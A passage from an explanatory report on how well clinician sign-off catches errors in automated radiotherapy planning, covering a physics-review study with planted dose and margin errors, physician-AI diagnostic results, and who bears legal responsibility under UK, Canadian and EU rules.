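Most of these rules depend on a qualified person approving the result. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors in fully automated* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of review on radiotherapy plans. Software at a Texas cancer centre contoured and planned prostate treatments for 20 patients. For five of them, the researchers had deliberately entered a wrong dose, a wrong safety margin around the target, or both. Five medical physicists then reviewed the plans as they would in normal work.

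The physicists were fairly good at spotting the wrong dose. Four of the five caught it in the first ten patients, and three did in the next ten. (The paper's overall figure of 80% doesn't match these counts.) None flagged a correct dose as wrong.

The protocol required margins of 4 mm behind the prostate and 6 mm in other directions, but in four patients the researchers had entered 3 mm all round. Two physicists never commented on margins, so they missed all four errors. The other three caught all four, but the percentages in the paper imply that they also objected to 31 of the 48 correct margins they checked.

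Experience made no apparent difference. In half of the patients, the name of the target structure stated whether its margin was standard, but that didn't help either. Of the three physicists who checked the margins, two measured them by hand, which is difficult in three dimensions, and the third recreated them in another program, which draws them slightly differently. None of them had a reliable way to check, so more effort would not have fixed the problem.

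The plans looked fine. According to their own figures, 98% of the prostate target received at least 59.0 Gy in the median case. When the researchers used the correct margin, that dose was 56.2 Gy, below the required 57 Gy.

The study included only five physicists, all from one centre, and did not test the oncologist's review. The error also came from a number that a person typed in, which the software then used to build a complete plan. Court and colleagues propose default margins, a warning when someone changes them, and an automatic check. They are adding the first two to their software. They expect these safeguards to work better than more training, but have not tested them yet.

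Sign-off protects patients even less when the person approving the work has not been trained to check it. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, by Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, describes an earlier test in which the staff who uploaded and approved contours had no training in checking them and detected none of the errors. The researchers concluded that a radiation oncologist must review the final contours and dose.

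Pairing physicians with AI doesn't guarantee that each will make up for the other's weaknesses. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for the model alone. Five radiology societies likewise note in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that recent studies cast doubt on whether people and AI reliably catch each other's mistakes.

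### Who is responsible when an error gets through

The Royal College of Radiologists holds whoever approves an AI contour responsible for its use, and Canadian regulators take the same view of clinic notes. This gives clinicians a strong reason to check, but it also makes them accountable for errors they may have no practical way to detect, such as the margins in Texas.

At the North American hospital, a physicist asked who would be legally responsible if the AI failed. An administrator answered that whoever was responsible must be able to veto the AI without retaliation. That person might also need time to review, a tool that can measure what they are approving, and a record of the software's known faults, all of which depend on the hospital or the vendor.

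National law, rather than professional responsibility, determines who pays compensation. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised product liability directive that counts software as a product. A patient harmed by defective AI that reaches the market after that date can claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence.

The patient still has to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm. That will be difficult if the hospital has kept only the approved contour, which doesn't show what the AI drew and what the clinician changed. The college advises departments to archive the AI's original output, because moving files between radiotherapy systems can erase the record of which software version produced them.
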